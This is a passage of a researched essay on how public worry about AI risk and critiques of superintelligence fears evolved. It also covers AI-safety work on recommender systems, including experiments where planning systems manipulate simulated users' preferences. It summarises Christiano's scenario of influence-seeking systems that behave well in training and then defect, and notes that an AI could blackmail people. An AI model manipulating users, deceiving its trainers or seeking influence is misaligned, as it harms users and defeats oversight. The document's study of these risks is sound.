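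The survey also gives a reason to doubt that anger at Facebook changed how people saw AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked some respondents which of ten products used AI. Most picked virtual assistants and driverless cars, but most did not pick Facebook's photo tagging, Google Search, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Some were probably inattentive and ticked few boxes. Still, Zuckerberg had just talked about Facebook's AI in two days of testimony to Congress, and a large part of the public apparently did not associate the company with AI. Many did distrust Facebook. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in it to develop AI, the worst result for any organisation in the survey, while 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies in general.

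Three other polls asked more directly whether AI was a threat:

- In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022).
- In a 2018 Brookings survey on the same list, 32% called AI a threat to humans and 24% said it was not.
- On 17 and 18 April 2019, ScottRasmussen.com and HarrisX (2019), in *57% See Artificial Intelligence as Threat to Human Race*, found that 57% of 1,004 registered voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race. 16% called the threat very serious.

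The third poll's figure was three points higher than in November 2018, but two samples of about a thousand people can easily differ by that much when opinion has not changed. The local broadcaster KREM reported the result under the headline *More Americans becoming afraid of artificial intelligence, poll finds*.

The polls also don't show that fear fell from 50% in 2017 to 32% in 2018 and then nearly doubled within a year, because the treatment of undecided people can account for a difference that looks like a large change in opinion. In the HarrisX poll, 57% saw a threat and 43% did not, which leaves nobody undecided. In the Brookings survey, 32% called AI a threat and 44% took neither side. Among those who did take a side, 57% called AI a threat, the same share as in the HarrisX poll, though the exact match is luck.

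A 2021 survey by the Stevens Institute of Technology, also listed by AI Impacts, is some evidence against a lasting change in what people feared. Privacy was the most common concern about AI, at 74%, but 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. Fewer were concerned about racial bias (47%) or gender bias (39%), though both had received a lot of press attention by then.

### Could worry have fallen and recovered?

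None of these polls shows a fall in worry about AI during the techlash, but they could have missed one because long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, as Our World in Data notes. Monmouth has only two readings, almost eight years apart. YouGov's British series has none between September 2016 and January 2022, and it begins nearly two years after Musk's remark about summoning a demon. If the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had pushed the British figure up to 12%, and it had dropped back to 5% by the following summer, the series would look the same as it does now.

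A more recent American series shows that worry can fall quickly. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In a survey that began in late November 2024, 36% were, MarketingProfs reported. Monmouth's two polls would not show a drop of that size in 2018 if concern had recovered by the second poll.

The wording of a question can also affect poll results more than several years of news. AI Impacts lists two polls from the first half of 2023 that asked Americans to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI. The consultancy Public First asked about the next hundred years and got a median answer of 1%, the third-lowest of the six options it offered. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100 and got a median of 15%. In April 2023, 46% told YouGov they were concerned, but only 4% in a Rethink Priorities poll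 picked AI as the single most likely cause of extinction.

YouGov ran a second poll to check whether its first had raised the 46% figure by alarming people. In the first, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI research, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", before asking about extinction. In the second, it moved the pause question to the end, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other possible causes. The result was again 46%. But only 43% were concerned about human extinction when asked before YouGov had suggested any causes, while 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. Naming a danger evidently makes people more likely to say it worries them, so polls that name AI probably overstate how much people worry about it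 the rest of the time.

A large and lasting fall in worry is therefore unlikely, but a temporary one is possible. Even if worry stayed level, people may have thought about AI less often while Facebook was in the news, and these polls were not designed to detect that.

### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Polls since 2025 mostly show more worry than the earlier ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Its question is the closest recent match to Monmouth's, though the pollster is different. In a Politico poll earlier that month, 63% feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

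Far fewer people choose AI when a poll asks them to pick from several dangers. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 Americans the question it had used in Britain about the most likely causes of human extinction, and 16% included AI among their three choices, compared with 55% for nuclear war (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The British figures from 2023 were almost the same, at 17% and 55%.

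Many of these opinions are still loosely held. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). These beliefs are compatible, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but few respondents can have worked out a view that combined them.

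Fear of extinction from AI has also begun to divide Americans by politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the university's survey respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In 2014, Hawking and colleagues had asked who would control AI and whether anyone could. Twelve years later, Americans were more worried about the first question, but nearly three-quarters were also worried about human survival.

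## Who said superintelligence was the wrong thing to fear, and when?

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Trump was elected about twenty months later. Several other well-known objections to the superintelligence warnings also date from before the election, when Facebook was still popular and few people had heard of Cambridge Analytica. The platform scandals can't have produced those objections, though they did change how critics used them.

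Critics made three arguments and often conflated them. Ng argued that superintelligence was too distant to be worth working on. Others said that talk of superintelligence was a distraction that took attention and money away from harms AI was already doing. Some later argued that corporations already behaved like the machine people feared. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. For instance, someone who expects superintelligence in 200 years may see no harm in a few philosophers thinking about it now.

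### Too far away to work on

Popular Science had dismissed Musk and Hawking for not being AI researchers, but Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had read nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was more worried that machines would take people's jobs. He repeated both points at a San Francisco conference a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

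Ng's argument rests on two premises, that superintelligence is very far off and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. It needs both, because people prepare for distant dangers when they know how, as engineers do for rising seas. Ng gave evidence for the first premise, but that evidence is weaker now, because language models became good at translation and much else within a decade. He mostly asserted the second. Stuart Russell answered it in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that researchers were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

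In September 2016 a panel of 17 researchers gave Ng's side more authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016), the first report of Stanford's AI100 study, considered how AI might affect eight areas of life, such as transport and health care, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". GeekWire set this finding against the warnings from Hawking and Musk, but Hawking and his co-authors had compared superintelligence to aliens due in a few decades, which is not an imminent threat. Russell agreed with the panel's sentence as worded. In an article reposted by the site gotcha!, Max Tegmark objected to a different claim, that superhuman robots were probably impossible, which he called controversial.

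Oren Etzioni, one of the 17, went further that month in MIT Technology Review, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 respondents chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

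Russell and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2018 survey of American attitudes to AI, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and he was worried. They added that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was close, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should ignore climate change too. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which did ask about the threat. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity, but only 29 replied, so the figure is shaky.

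Etzioni responded on 2 November, six days before the election. He apologised for having quoted an unnamed colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### The White House report

The Obama administration published its own report on 12 October 2016. In the covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), two of the president's advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The council concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", in a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

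The council's reason was different from Ng's. It thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the government should deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term ones. MIRI still called the report "very promising".

If the council was right, the two kinds of danger hardly compete, which would also weaken the distraction argument. That is plausible for a government that had almost no AI policies in 2016, but less so for research, because researchers who find a better way to protect medical records will not learn from it how to correct a system that resists correction.

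The White House had also asked for outside comments and received 161. MIRI's selection includes one from the AI association whose fellows Etzioni had surveyed. The association wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but it still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce thought that people who feared rogue AI were assuming machines could become sentient, although Russell had expressly denied that consciousness was the worry.

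A few people thought the report was too calm. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) complained that it mentioned comparisons between AI and mobile computing, and said the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

These verdicts came from overlapping groups of people. Etzioni sat on the Stanford panel, and so did the law professor Ryan Calo, who then helped to organise the White House workshops. The agreement between the verdicts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it probably reflected the mood in the field. An AI safety researcher who was beginning a doctorate around then later recalled that colleagues had stopped mocking the subject openly and were polite but uninterested. Their views ranged from "you're wasting your time" to milder forms of that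 criticism. Some had begun to call the subject a distraction because they thought real AI was so far off. This is one person's memory, roughly ten years afterwards, but it places the start of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics before the height of the techlash.

### Crawford and the distraction argument

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distraction argument to a wide readership on 25 June 2016 with *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, an opinion piece in The New York Times. She wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. "This hand-wringing is a distraction", she argued, from the sexism, racism and other discrimination that engineers were building into AI systems. She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias, and suggested that the loudest voices on superintelligence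 were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat might be an "artificially intelligent apex predator".

Crawford and Calo developed the argument in the journal Nature the day after the White House report came out. Hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote, but nobody had an agreed method for measuring what it did to people over time. They gave several examples:

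- ProPublica's investigation of court software had found it almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future offenders as it was white defendants.
- In Chicago, an algorithm picked out people who were likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study they cited, this made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.
- A program for predicting complications from pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further treatment, and the program learned that they were safe.

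All these systems did harm because they were crude. Crawford and Calo quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that people worry about computers becoming too smart and taking over the world, when in fact "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The article mentions Facebook once, for removing a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam and then making an exception for it. Crawford and Calo did not mention false news or political advertising, though the election was less than four weeks away.

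Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems already in use are harming people.
2. The attention, money and talent available for AI's dangers are limited, and superintelligence takes a significant share of them.
3. If superintelligence got less, present harms would get more.
4. Present harms have the better claim.

Crawford and Calo gave good evidence for the first premise and very little for the next two. For instance, Musk probably wouldn't have spent his $10 million on checking court software for racial bias instead. Their complaint that thought experiments dominated public debate was stronger, since time at a conference is limited. But the White House report, which came out of workshops they had helped to run, doesn't fit the complaint. It had a section on justice, fairness and accountability, and it concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

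Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assessed the version of the argument that critics used after ChatGPT. As they reconstruct it, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they considered whether it was real, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would take attention or resources away from present harms. They found little support for most of these claims. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts. Executives also dominate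 policy discussions in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually play down risks.

Swoboda and colleagues accepted that there can be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning up the data that AI systems learn from, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. Much of their evidence on attention and funding comes from the 2023 comparison of followers, grants and Google searches, so it is not independent of it. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

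In 2016, Crawford described rich men who misjudged which danger mattered. By 2023, many critics instead suspected companies of encouraging fears of extinction for their own benefit. The techlash had probably made that suspicion more believable, because people had watched Facebook explain itself to Congress.

The philosopher Huw Price focused on the fourth premise. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Crawford and Calo had made a similar argument in the same journal seven years earlier. Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

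Price suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard. Airlines have about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he thought the acceptable risk from an AI that could kill everyone should certainly be no higher. With eight billion people alive, even a risk of one in 10 million means 800 expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extremely sure, and Price did not think Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure. He also asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

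Price's principle is sound, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction deserves no attention at all. But it doesn't settle how much attention extinction should get. Crawford could accept the principle and still think that defendants in American courts were getting far too little attention.

### Cegłowski's talk

On 29 October 2016, ten days before the election, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made versions of all three arguments in a talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". The written version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), begins with what he takes Bostrom to assume: minds are made of ordinary matter, much greater intelligence than ours is possible, and computers can still become far smaller and faster. In this account, an AI would also work at computer speed and want to improve itself, so it could surpass humans very quickly.

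Cegłowski found this "somewhat silly". He said that Stephen Hawking, one of the most brilliant people alive, could not talk his cat into a carrier, so a machine without a body might be unable to control people however clever it was. He also said that real progress in AI came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. Such networks had no part that an AI could keep adjusting to make itself smarter, except by retraining them on more data.

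Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in January 2017 in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He wrote that an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone over the internet to put it there, and that people are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail. This refuted Cegłowski's cat argument, which was a poor one. Cegłowski's point about data was better, and Gray conceded that it might be true of existing systems. But he argued that people should start work on safety early because the problem was important and hard, even if superintelligence was not close.

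Cegłowski's distraction argument was that the industry had built "a very powerful system of social control" and left it to people who were preoccupied with "a crazy idea". He compared them to atomic scientists who worried only about whether the first bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. The comparison doesn't quite support him, because the real physicists had time both to check that risk and to build the bomb. As he had explained at the start of the talk, they took the possibility seriously, did the calculation and found an adequate margin of safety.

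Gray thought that attention to one danger would probably increase attention to related ones, much as news about the Gulf conflict had increased concern about the recession in Zhu's study. Neither he nor Cegłowski offered evidence of how attention to one of AI's dangers affected attention to the others.

They also disagreed about surveillance. Cegłowski argued that people who expected AI to come from data would want to collect as much of it as possible. Gray could not see how believing superintelligence was dangerous would change anyone's view of privacy. He was right about researchers at a small institute like his own, which had no users to collect data from. But some people who feared superintelligence were also trying to build advanced AI. Sam Altman, whom Cegłowski singled out for criticism, had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others ten months earlier.

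In the part of the talk closest to the techlash, Cegłowski criticised the character of AI believers in Silicon Valley. Bostrom had listed six abilities that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski said the believers seemed to be using the list as a guide to their own behaviour, which he called "AI cosplay". He compared them to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster, and predicted that their methods would provoke "a backlash by non-technical people who don't like to be manipulated".

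Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk just before Christmas, and did so again almost ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Many readers must have come across it only after Trump's victory, when a warning about social control would have seemed more urgent than it had in October.

### Facebook enters the argument

After the election, Ng began saying that superintelligence was a distraction as well as too distant. In March 2017, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" a much more serious issue. He meant job losses, which he had worried about since 2015, so the change had little or nothing to do with Facebook.

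The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci did discuss Facebook, in a TED talk about online advertising and persuasion in September 2017, the same month that the company disclosed the Russian advertisements. She called robots running amok a distant danger. She thought people should be more afraid of how the powerful would use AI to control and manipulate them in ways they might not notice.

Her argument began with the sweets beside a supermarket checkout. A shop puts them where children will see them, but has to use the same display for everyone. A platform can try a different approach on each person, and its software can find weaknesses that nobody told it to look for. She suggested an algorithm that learned who was likely to buy tickets to Las Vegas might pick out people with bipolar disorder who were about to become manic and overspend, without anyone at the company knowing. She also said that after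 she watched videos of Trump's rallies on YouTube for her research, the site began to recommend white supremacist ones.

Crawford's examples were of software that made bad judgements about people, whereas Tufekci feared software that was too good at influencing them. Her fear is closer to Bostrom's, because both involve a system that pursues a narrow goal by methods its makers did not choose. The main difference is that in her account the company could switch the system off but earned too much from it to want to.

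Tufekci argued that either Facebook's advertisements did not work, in which case the company was a half-trillion-dollar con, or its influence was a serious worry. But Facebook can make a fortune from advertisements that have only a small effect, without being able to control anyone. Suppose a shop pays $500 to show an advertisement to 100,000 people, and the number who buy something rises from 100 to 120. If the shop makes $50 on each sale, it earns an extra $1,000 and will happily advertise again, though it has changed the behaviour of only one person in 5,000.

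Her best evidence was an experiment from the 2010 congressional elections, in which Facebook encouraged 61 million users to vote and showed most of them which of their friends had done so. Researchers estimated that this produced 340,000 extra votes, or about one for every 180 people who got the message. The effect on each person was tiny, but it could decide a close election if a company encouraged only one side's supporters. However, the experiment measured turnout, and later studies have found it much harder to change whom people vote for.

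### Corporations as the feared machine

On 18 December 2017 BuzzFeed News published an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Chiang began with Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself and picking more until it has turned the whole world into strawberry fields. Chiang noted that most people find this absurd, and wondered why so many technologists do not. He answered that they already knew organisations that behave this way, because start-ups pursue growth single-mindedly, ignore the damage and try to destroy their competitors. He wrote that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

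Chiang thought such a machine lacked insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. Corporations lacked it too. Their employees were capable of insight, but the market did not reward them for using it. He accepted that the doomsayers were probably sincere, but thought their fear came from being unable to see moderation as a virtue, and that people could learn more from it about technology companies than about AI.

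The comparison with corporations was older than the techlash. In 2010 Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, described corporations as non-human organisms with their own goals that had in effect invaded the planet. Even MIRI had made the comparison eleven months before Chiang, in Gray's reply to Cegłowski. Cegłowski had argued that a complex mind would have complex motives, and Gray replied that a corporation trying to maximise its value has one simple goal and a very complicated organisation for pursuing it.

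Chiang argues in his essay that companies do serious damage by chasing a narrow measure of success. He also argues that technologists fear superintelligence because they are projecting their own habits onto machines, and so the fear is probably mistaken. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with an essay called *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He objected to treating a claim about computers as a claim about something else. A theory about why people believe something does not show that it is false, and a greedy executive may still be right about the danger. The projection theory also fits the history badly. Dafoe and Russell had listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to the risk. All four were academics or mathematicians,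 and in 1960 Wiener had clearly stated the problem of giving a machine the wrong objective, long before Silicon Valley had start-ups of the sort Chiang described. Projection can't explain where the idea came from, though it might help to explain why it later appealed to billionaires.

Chiang's first claim may even be a reason to worry more. If organisations of ordinary, decent people can pursue a harmful goal for years and resist correction, it is easier to believe that a machine could too. Corporations also have limits that a superintelligence might not. They need workers and customers, they act slowly, and governments can break them up or fine them, as the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty showed in 2019, whatever its weaknesses.

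The techlash influenced this argument more than the other two. Stross had made the comparison long before, but by the end of 2017 Chiang could expect his readers to think of a particular company.

### Harris, and the charge of exaggeration

In a talk in San Francisco in April 2019, Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google and then co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argued that technology had already overwhelmed human weaknesses. He said this had happened long before the moment everyone was watching for, when technology would exceed human strengths and take people's jobs or outsmart them. A recommender system can exploit its users' vanity, outrage or need for approval without being cleverer than they are. Harris blamed this exploitation for addiction, polarisation and shortened attention spans, which he together called "human downgrading".

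Harris described platforms and superintelligence as part of the same progression, with platforms coming earlier. He was not really arguing that superintelligence was the wrong thing to fear, though a listener could conclude either that the later danger was unimportant or that it was a worse form of something already happening. By March 2023 he was warning about AI, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, written with Yuval Harari and Aza Raskin.

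His claim is hard to test because nobody has a scale for comparing technology with human weakness. Slot machines have exploited some of the same weaknesses for more than a century. Even if this danger came first, that would not make superintelligence less dangerous.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, made a broader objection in a February 2021 essay. He accused Harris and other critics of platforms of "criti-hype", criticism that repeats an industry's exaggerations but presents them as bad news instead of good. In his view, companies told advertisers that they could predict and shape what people do, and the critics were horrified by the claim without asking whether it was true. Vinsel's targets included *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Harris repeated his argument, and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019).

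The Cambridge Analytica affair supports Vinsel's argument, since many of the firm's critics had believed Alexander Nix's sales pitch. Some people who accused Bostrom's readers of falling for science fiction had been just as credulous about Facebook.

Vinsel's objection is much weaker against Crawford. The court software and the pneumonia program could hurt people without being powerful if judges and doctors relied on them when they were wrong, and Crawford and Calo could cite studies of the programs' mistakes.

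## Did AI-risk researchers take up the platforms as a subject?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell presented social media as an early case of the failure he had been warning about since 2014. Platforms use recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees, usually to maximise a measure such as clicks or viewing time. Russell argued that a system built to get clicks would do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like, since it could then feed them items they were likely to click on. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*,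 a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising.

Russell had argued in 2014 that a system will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out. The goal of the platforms' software covers clicks but not what happens to the person clicking. In his 2019 talk, Tristan Harris blamed platforms for exploiting weaknesses people already have. Russell went further and claimed that the software learns to change people because it earns more reward from them afterwards.

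### Why changing the user can pay

The mechanism needs a reward, a user whose tastes change with what they see, and a system that chooses each item partly for its effect on later clicks.

Suppose a site shows a user one political video a day for two days, and its software earns a point for each click. On the first day the user has a 50% chance of clicking on a moderate video and a 40% chance of clicking on an extreme one. A moderate video doesn't change the user's tastes, but an extreme one does, so that on the second day the user has an 80% chance of clicking on an extreme video and a 30% chance of clicking on a moderate one.

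| First day | Second day | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moderate | Extreme | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Extreme | Moderate | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Extreme | Extreme | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A system that looks only one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the moderate video. The next day it faces the same choice and shows the moderate video again, for a total of 1.0. A system that plans over both days gives up 0.1 of a click on the first day to gain 0.3 on the second. It can learn by trial and error that the last row of the table gets the most clicks, without any concept of politics or minds.

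Engineers set how much the future counts with the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the next day's clicks. Changing the user gives a higher discounted total if 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true whenever γ is above one third. If the site runs indefinitely, the threshold falls to one quarter, because the extra 0.3 recurs every day. The one-step system has a γ of 0, so accepting fewer clicks today never raises its total.

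A one-step system can still change people by accident. If the extreme video had a 55% chance of a click on the first day, the system would show it for that reason alone, and the user's tastes would shift just the same. Someone who saw only the videos and the user's later opinions could not tell which kind of system had chosen the videos. The claim that ranking by engagement has harmful effects, which could be true of any system, therefore needs to be tested separately from the claim that a system manipulates users to make them easier to predict. Such manipulation requires planning, and showing that it happened would require evidence that the system passed up early clicks to get more later.

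Russell's word "predictable" fits a system rewarded for accurate predictions better than one rewarded for clicks, though the two rewards often go together. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the site nothing.

The forum poster who asked the question accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that any existing one did. Changing people is hard, and a company can usually gain more by finding out what they already like. In the example, a system that chose better moderate videos and so raised the chance of a click from 50% to 65% on both days would average 1.3 clicks, more than the manipulative plan. Someone pointed out in reply that Facebook had at least experimented with using reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that can take later rewards into account, to decide when to send notifications. Such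 a system could plan ahead, but the person replying conceded that Facebook's paper did not show whether a short-sighted method would have done as well.

### From an example to a research topic

Some researchers had the idea before Russell's book. Samuel Albanie and colleagues had described social networks' algorithms as "unknowable manipulators" by January 2017, and in 2019 the subject became part of the main discussions of alignment.

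In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, expected machine learning to make people much better at getting whatever they can measure. He rejected the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. In his scenario, as the gap between these two abilities grows, companies increase their measured profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

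The second half of the post is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in training in order to gain it. Such systems might behave usefully until a war or a major cyberattack gave them a reason to stop.

Christiano's essay does not mention Facebook or any other platform, but its first half is similar enough to the complaints of 2018 that one reader asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. Christiano still thought the stakes were existential, and he agreed in the discussion that robots would take over shortly after people lost control.

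Two months later, Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, proposed that people worried about advanced AI should work on the platforms directly. They opened with a quotation from Harris's organisation. They argued that feeds maximise clicks and time spent because these are easy to measure, although they are only weakly related to what users care about. Better feeds might learn from what users would choose after reflection, or let them describe long-term goals, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, in ordinary language.

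Their main argument was that this would be good practice for aligning far more capable systems. Recommender systems have billions of users, so researchers could test ways of learning human values on a realistic scale and quickly find out which ones failed. Intelligence agencies and spammers constantly attack these systems, which makes them a good test of robustness. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommender systems would solve 1% to 10% of the whole alignment problem. They also estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, and that making this time 1% better would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

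Readers raised several objections. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was unconvinced that recommender systems were causing a major problem, and thought anyone mainly concerned about advanced AI should work on that instead. An engineer who had worked on Netflix's recommendations said he did not know what it would mean to align them, since nobody had a way to measure it. He added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it has less reason than an advertising business to keep people watching against their better judgement. In October 2021 the writers added a note agreeing with Shah that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". They kept the argument about practice, which does not depend on that evidence.

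They had themselves raised the more worrying possibility that people who came to trust well-behaved feeds might hand over more decisions to AI, and that the methods that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems.

These writers saw the platforms as an illustration of a danger they already believed in, or as a place to practise for it. They still mainly feared loss of control, so this was not a reframing of AI risk. Work on the platforms was also a small part of the field. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that probably fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full-time on aligning recommender systems with what users value.

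### Experiments on simulated users

Planning may give a system an incentive to change people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that building the system to look only one step ahead does not always remove that incentive.

In one of their tests, a simple program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that counts only the current round should therefore never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way hardly ever did. The researchers then added a second layer of training, in which they ran many copies of the program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups the programs often learned to cooperate,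 although each one still counted only the current round. A program that had cooperated earlier was receiving the extra points when the scores were compared, so it was more likely to be copied.

Cooperating corresponds to changing a user now to get more clicks later. A company that runs two versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with more clicks does something similar by hand, so it might select a feed that changes its users even if nobody built a system that plans. Krueger and colleagues did not study any company's tests, so this is only a possibility.

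They also simulated a simple news site. Each article shown to users increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the second layer of training, the site's software predicted clicks more accurately, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The researchers had written those changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows that training can take advantage of them but does not measure how large they are in real life. They also tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier choices. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

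*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing Russell's claim. The researchers simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly than others, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table gives the average total for each kind of system. The last column uses users' initial tastes to score the items they chose.

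| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The planning system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' tastes to those that were easiest to serve. By the users' original standards, what they ended up choosing was worth nothing. The short-sighted system shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty mostly fixed this but reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. The paper describes that loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant.

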